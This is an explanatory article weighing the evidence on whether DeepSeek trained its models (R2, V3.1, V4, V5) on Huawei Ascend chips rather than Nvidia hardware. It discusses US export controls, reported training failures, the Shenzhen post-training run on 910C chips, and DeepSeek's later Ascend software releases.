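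But DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, American-designed chips that Nvidia could legally export because the first version of the US export rules had a loophole. RAND argues that effective rules from the start would have forced DeepSeek to use H20s. If arithmetic speed were the only limit, V3's 54 days of pre-training would have taken about a year on the same number of H20s. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) likewise concludes that DeepSeek used its hardware efficiently but still needed highly sophisticated chips, which it obtained through gaps and delays in the controls.

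One serious argument against the export controls rests on DeepSeek's success but doesn't depend on Huawei. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that scarcity forced Chinese engineers to find more efficient training methods, so the controls may be speeding up China's progress. It treats leading-edge Chinese chips as a future development. CSIS replies that American laboratories were pursuing efficiency too, and that the argument ignores how much further China might have got with unrestricted chips. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same results.

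Training a model on Ascend chips would have been evidence of poor enforcement of US export controls at least as much as of Chinese self-sufficiency, because Huawei relied on foreign suppliers for parts of them. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC in Taiwan had made more than two million Ascend 910B dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for Huawei's shell companies in violation of those controls. Industry sources added that Huawei had stockpiled memory, mostly from Samsung in South Korea.

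Huawei's actual role in early 2025 still posed a problem for the export controls, though a smaller one. Inference and training compete for the same chips. DeepSeek wrote that it moved H800 servers from inference to research and training at night, when fewer people used its service. A Chinese laboratory that could serve its users on Ascend chips would have more Nvidia chips left for training. This matters more as inference takes up a larger share of computing, and CSIS cites a Barclays forecast that inference would make up 70% of demand for AI computing by 2026.

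## Has DeepSeek trained any later model on Huawei chips?

Huawei says its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller of two models that DeepSeek released in April 2026. DeepSeek did not disclose all the hardware it used to train V4, and there is no good public evidence that it has pre-trained any released model mainly on Ascend chips. It reportedly tried and failed to train R2 on them in 2025, and reportedly plans to use them for V5 in 2027. A Shenzhen team outside DeepSeek post-trained a DeepSeek model on Ascend chips in 2026.

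### R2: an attempt that failed

The *Financial Times*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to adopt Ascend chips after R1, and that the company tried to train R2 on them. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept working with Huawei on inference.

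Industry insiders told the newspaper that Chinese chips were unstable, with slow links between them and worse software than Nvidia's. All three problems hurt training more than inference. These general complaints about the hardware make the failure plausible, but they don't establish what went wrong in DeepSeek's run or whether it failed in pre-training or post-training.

A later account from China is broadly consistent with this. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* translates reporting by Zhou Xinyu of the Chinese outlet 36Kr, who learned that DeepSeek had "a relatively serious case of training failure" in mid-2025. One insider told 36Kr that DeepSeek was struggling to re-adapt to different chips and that its staff disagreed about the direction of training. 36Kr also attributes V4's delay partly to moving DeepSeek's training framework from Nvidia to Ascend. The timing of the failure fits R2, although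 the translated passage does not mention that model.

### V3.1: a number format for future chips

DeepSeek released V3.1, an update of V3, in the same month as the *Financial Times* report. The company said the model used UE8M0 FP8, a format it had designed for Chinese chips that would soon be released. Readers could easily take this as a hint that DeepSeek had trained the model on Chinese chips.

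An 8-bit number can cover only a narrow range of values, so engineers store FP8 numbers in blocks and give each block a scale, a single number that multiplies everything in it. UE8M0 is a format for storing that scale. It uses all eight bits for the exponent, leaving none for a sign or fractional digits, so the scale can only be a power of two. If the ideal scale for a block is 0.013, for example, the nearest choices are 1/128 (about 0.008) and 1/64 (about 0.016), and the engineers would pick 1/64 so that the largest number in the block still fits. This rounding loses some precision, but the scale takes up one byte instead of the four needed for a standard 32-bit scale, and multiplying by a power of two takes a chip very little computation.

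Built-in support lets a chip use the format quickly, but chips without it can still produce numbers in the format. An H800, for example, can easily round a scale to a power of two. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, support the same kind of scale because it belongs to an open industry standard. The format is therefore evidence about which chips DeepSeek hoped people would run V3.1 on, but it gives little evidence about where DeepSeek trained the model.

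Another, more direct reason to doubt the hint is that most of the computation behind V3.1 took place on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek built V3.1 by taking V3-Base, which it had pre-trained on Nvidia H800s, and training it on about 840 billion more tokens. That is less than 6% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used in the original pre-training, so most of the computation was on Nvidia chips whatever hardware handled the extra tokens.

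### V4: Huawei's claim about the smaller model

V4 comes in two versions. According to Quartz (2026), V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for each token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active.

A few hours after DeepSeek released the V4 preview on 24 April, Huawei said that DeepSeek had used its chips for part of V4-Flash's training, Baptista reported for Reuters. Huawei's statement is the best evidence that Ascend chips helped to train a model that DeepSeek released, but Huawei sells the chips, and it did not specify the stage of training or the share of the work. It also did not say that its chips had helped to train V4-Pro, which needs nearly four times as much arithmetic per token as Flash. DeepSeek did not say whether it had trained V4 on Nvidia chips, as it had V3 and R1.

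Other articles made the claim broader. A second Reuters story, published by BNN Bloomberg as *DeepSeek previews new AI model adapted to run on Huawei chips* (2026), said Huawei's chips contributed to "some of the V4's training process", without limiting this to Flash. Fortune (2026) attributed the claim to DeepSeek and dropped the word "some". Tom's Hardware wrote that V4 avoided the Nvidia supply chain "entirely by training on domestic Ascend chips". Quartz was more careful and called the split between Huawei and Nvidia unknown.

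Even the narrow version may be too strong. Zhang (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced*, describes Huawei's announcement of the same day differently. According to Zhang, Huawei adapted its Ascend A3 supernode, a large cluster of tightly linked chips, to V4 and supplied "a complete training reference implementation" so that companies could fine-tune the model. That code would be for other companies' training, so it would not be evidence of how DeepSeek trained V4. Huawei may well have said both things, but they are similar enough that a reporter could have mistaken one for the other.

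V4's technical report doesn't settle whether DeepSeek trained the model on Huawei chips. A forum user, nsoonhui, quotes the report as saying that DeepSeek validated a method of dividing experts among chips on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. The quoted sentence gives speedups of 1.50 to 1.73 times for ordinary inference, and up to 1.96 times for tasks such as generating trial answers in reinforcement learning. The user admits the quotation came from DeepSeek's chatbot and wasn't checked, but ChinaTalk also reports that MegaMoE, a related piece of V4's code, runs on Ascend. Testing a method on Ascend chips doesn't show that DeepSeek pre-trained a model on them.

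The reference to reinforcement learning suggests one way Huawei's claim could be true. Ascend chips could have generated trial answers during V4-Flash's post-training while Nvidia chips computed the weight updates. This is speculation, but it would fit Huawei's wording and the fact that Ascend chips are better at inference than at training.

ChinaTalk concludes that DeepSeek still trained V4 on Nvidia chips, though elsewhere in the same article it says only that the model "probably" relied on them. It draws on a Chinese technology blogger, Digital Life Kha'Zix, who read the technical report and found that training still used Nvidia's software ecosystem. The blogger also found several changes that make V4 easier to move to Chinese hardware:

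- DeepSeek used MXFP4, an open format that stores numbers in four bits, in post-training and inference.
- It wrote much of V4's low-level code in TileLang, a language that engineers can compile for different chips, where it had previously relied on CUDA.
- It developed MegaMoE to reduce the time that chips spend waiting for one another when they exchange tokens between experts.

These changes would help with both training and inference on Ascend chips, but they don't show that DeepSeek had already trained a model on them. DeepSeek's decision to give Huawei, but not American chipmakers, early access to V4 doesn't show this either. Baptista says the purpose of such access is performance tuning, which chipmakers usually do so that a finished model runs well on their products.

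DeepSeek probably pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips, at least the Pro version, and may have used Ascend chips to a limited extent in training Flash.

### The allegation about Blackwell chips

Reuters reported in February 2026 that an unnamed senior Trump administration official said DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules barred Nvidia from selling there. Reuters could not learn how the official had obtained the information.

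Nvidia had already responded to a similar report in December 2025, when the news site The Information wrote that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells. The company said it had seen no substantiation and called such smuggling "farfetched", but said it would pursue any tip. Nvidia has an obvious interest in denying that its products reach China illegally. According to BNN Bloomberg, DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but has not commented on whether the export rules covered them.

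The model's design doesn't show who is right. MXFP4 would suit a company that owned Blackwell chips just as well as one preparing for Huawei's Ascend 950, because both chips have built-in support for 4-bit formats. ChinaTalk believes that DeepSeek has been stuck with older Hopper chips, and that its best hope of catching up is for Huawei to make enough 950s.

If the official is right, DeepSeek trained V4 on better American chips than it admits to owning. That would be a serious breach of export controls. It would also mean Huawei played a smaller part in V4, since a company with enough Blackwells would have less need for Ascend chips.

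### The Shenzhen run of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced a large training run of V4-Pro on Huawei chips. According to Feng, Huawei worked with three research bodies in the city: the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, Harbin Institute of Technology's local campus and a big-data research institute. The team, which did not include DeepSeek, post-trained the finished model on a cluster of at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs.

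The Chinese coverage could mislead in the same way. The headline of 快科技's *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* (2026) announces the "full-parameter training" of a trillion-parameter model on domestic hardware, but the article makes clear that this was post-training and describes it as the first such project by a third party.

The "full-parameter" claim is still meaningful, because many teams reduce the hardware they need for fine-tuning by freezing a large model's original parameters and training a small set of new ones. The Shenzhen team updated all 1.6 trillion parameters. If it used the same storage formats as DeepSeek did for V3, each parameter would need 12 bytes, including its gradient and optimizer averages. The total would be 19.2 TB, enough to fill the memory of 150 Ascend 910C chips, at 128 GB each, before they stored any intermediate results.

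*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), the team's paper, explains how the team made the run efficient. With the open-source recipe it started from, the 910Cs reached only 11.67% model FLOPs utilization. Communication took 52% of the chips' working time. Almost half of that was spent combining partial results between chips that shared a layer's arithmetic or worked on different batches, and more than a third was spent passing data between groups of chips that held different layers. Sending tokens to their experts, which had been a heavy burden for DeepSeek's H800s, took less than 8% of the total time, which the team attributes to the supernode's fast links.

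Sparse attention was also a bottleneck. V4 uses it to pick out the most relevant earlier tokens and ignore the rest, which saves computation but makes the chips fetch data from scattered places in memory. On the 910C, the circuits meant for sparse attention's arithmetic were busy only about 9.5% of the time, compared with more than 90% for ordinary matrix multiplication. The backward pass of sparse attention was one of the slowest operations. Inference has no backward pass, which is one reason it is easier to move to Ascend than training.

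The engineers changed how they divided the model among chips, moved some work to ordinary processors, and used an AI agent to help rewrite the slowest routines. Utilization rose to 34.22%, close to the 35% calculated above for V3 on H800s, though it is a percentage of a lower peak speed. 快科技 reports a final utilization of 34.9% and 27 seconds per step. The paper's communication figures imply about 78 seconds per step at the start, so the speedup is nearly the same in both accounts.

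The task was operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling deliveries or allocating resources. The team first trained the models on more text about the subject, then fine-tuned them on examples with solutions. It calls the first step "continued pre-training", a standard but confusing name, since the step starts from a finished model. On four tests, V4-Pro's average score rose from 70.16% to 77.33%, and V4-Flash's from about 60.5% to 71.81%.

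The run included backward passes and updated every parameter, so it is better evidence for Huawei's chips than a run spent mostly on generating trial answers would be. But it was small. 快科技 reports just over 1,500 steps, which on 1,000 chips would take about 11,000 chip-hours at 27 seconds per step, or about 33,000 at the initial 78 seconds. V3's pre-training took 2.66 million H800-hours. The Shenzhen team showed that a thousand 910Cs can train a very large model efficiently for a day or so, but pre-training requires a cluster to run for weeks or months.

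### The leaked investor call

Another obstacle is the supply of chips. In July 2026, Liang Wenfeng spent about four hours answering questions from investors in DeepSeek's first institutional fundraising round, and an apparent transcript of the call then spread online. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham note that Bloomberg later reported that DeepSeek had paused its next round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak. This report makes it likely that the call took place, but does not authenticate the transcript.

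According to the unverified transcript, DeepSeek was offered about 16,000 Ascend cards but would need about 200,000 to train a frontier model. Sixteen thousand is nearly eight times the number of chips in V3's cluster, so the complaint, if genuine, is that Huawei can't supply enough for a much larger model. That is plausible, since ChinaTalk cites a Reuters report that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, and an order of 200,000 would take more than a quarter of them.

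Quality problems reduce the supply further. Shan and Patel (2026) report in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, written for SemiAnalysis, that only a fraction of the 950's processor dies and memory stacks meet their target specification. Huawei sorts the rest into weaker versions of the chip.

### DeepSeek's own use of Ascend chips

DeepSeek has invested heavily in software for Huawei's hardware. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend versions of its main low-level tools, including DeepGEMM, which multiplies matrices, and DeepEP, which carries tokens between experts on different chips. Training needs such tools as much as inference does, so this release is better evidence that DeepSeek intends to train on Ascend than another announcement that a finished model runs on it would be. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027.

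On 1 December DeepSeek then released the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash, a later version of the smaller model, on Ascend 950DT chips. The announcement, reproduced in 金融界's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026), includes measurements from the live service. With inputs averaging 98,000 tokens, the median user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token of the answer and then received 138 tokens a second.

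The short wait is largely due to caching. 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) reports that the service could reuse earlier results for 97.2% of its input, which left fewer than 3,000 new tokens to process in an average request. Even so, the figures come from real traffic, which is a harder test than a demonstration.

DeepSeek now serves at least one model to users on Huawei chips, as a false story claimed it did in early 2025. But the December release is inference code, so it doesn't show how DeepSeek trained V4.1 Flash. It may affect training mainly indirectly, by freeing other high-end chips, as Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the Chinese institute CCID, told 科技日报.

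### The plan for V5

The clearest report of a plan to pre-train a DeepSeek model on Ascend chips concerns V5. On 3 November 2026, the Chinese financial news agency Cailianshe reported the plan, citing several people in the supply chain (东方财富网, *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练*, 2026). TechNode took its version from STAR Market Daily, which belongs to Cailianshe, so the two articles should count as one report. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, adds that the Ascend 950 would be the "core" training hardware, which does not rule out other chips.

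Cailianshe also reported that DeepSeek had until then used Ascend chips mainly for inference, and that the Shenzhen run involved no pre-training. Its story does not mention a large Ascend contribution to V4's training, though a reporter eager to celebrate Chinese chips would have had good reason to mention one.

The plan is more credible than the rumours about R2 and V4 were in early 2025, because DeepSeek now has the low-level software and Huawei designed the 950DT for training as well as for generating answers. Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, says it pre-trained its large model LongCat 2.0 on Chinese chips, so Cailianshe goes too far in suggesting that V5 would be the first test of whether a leading Chinese model can be pre-trained on domestic hardware. DeepSeek's own record is less encouraging, because its last reported attempt to switch ended with a return to Nvidia.
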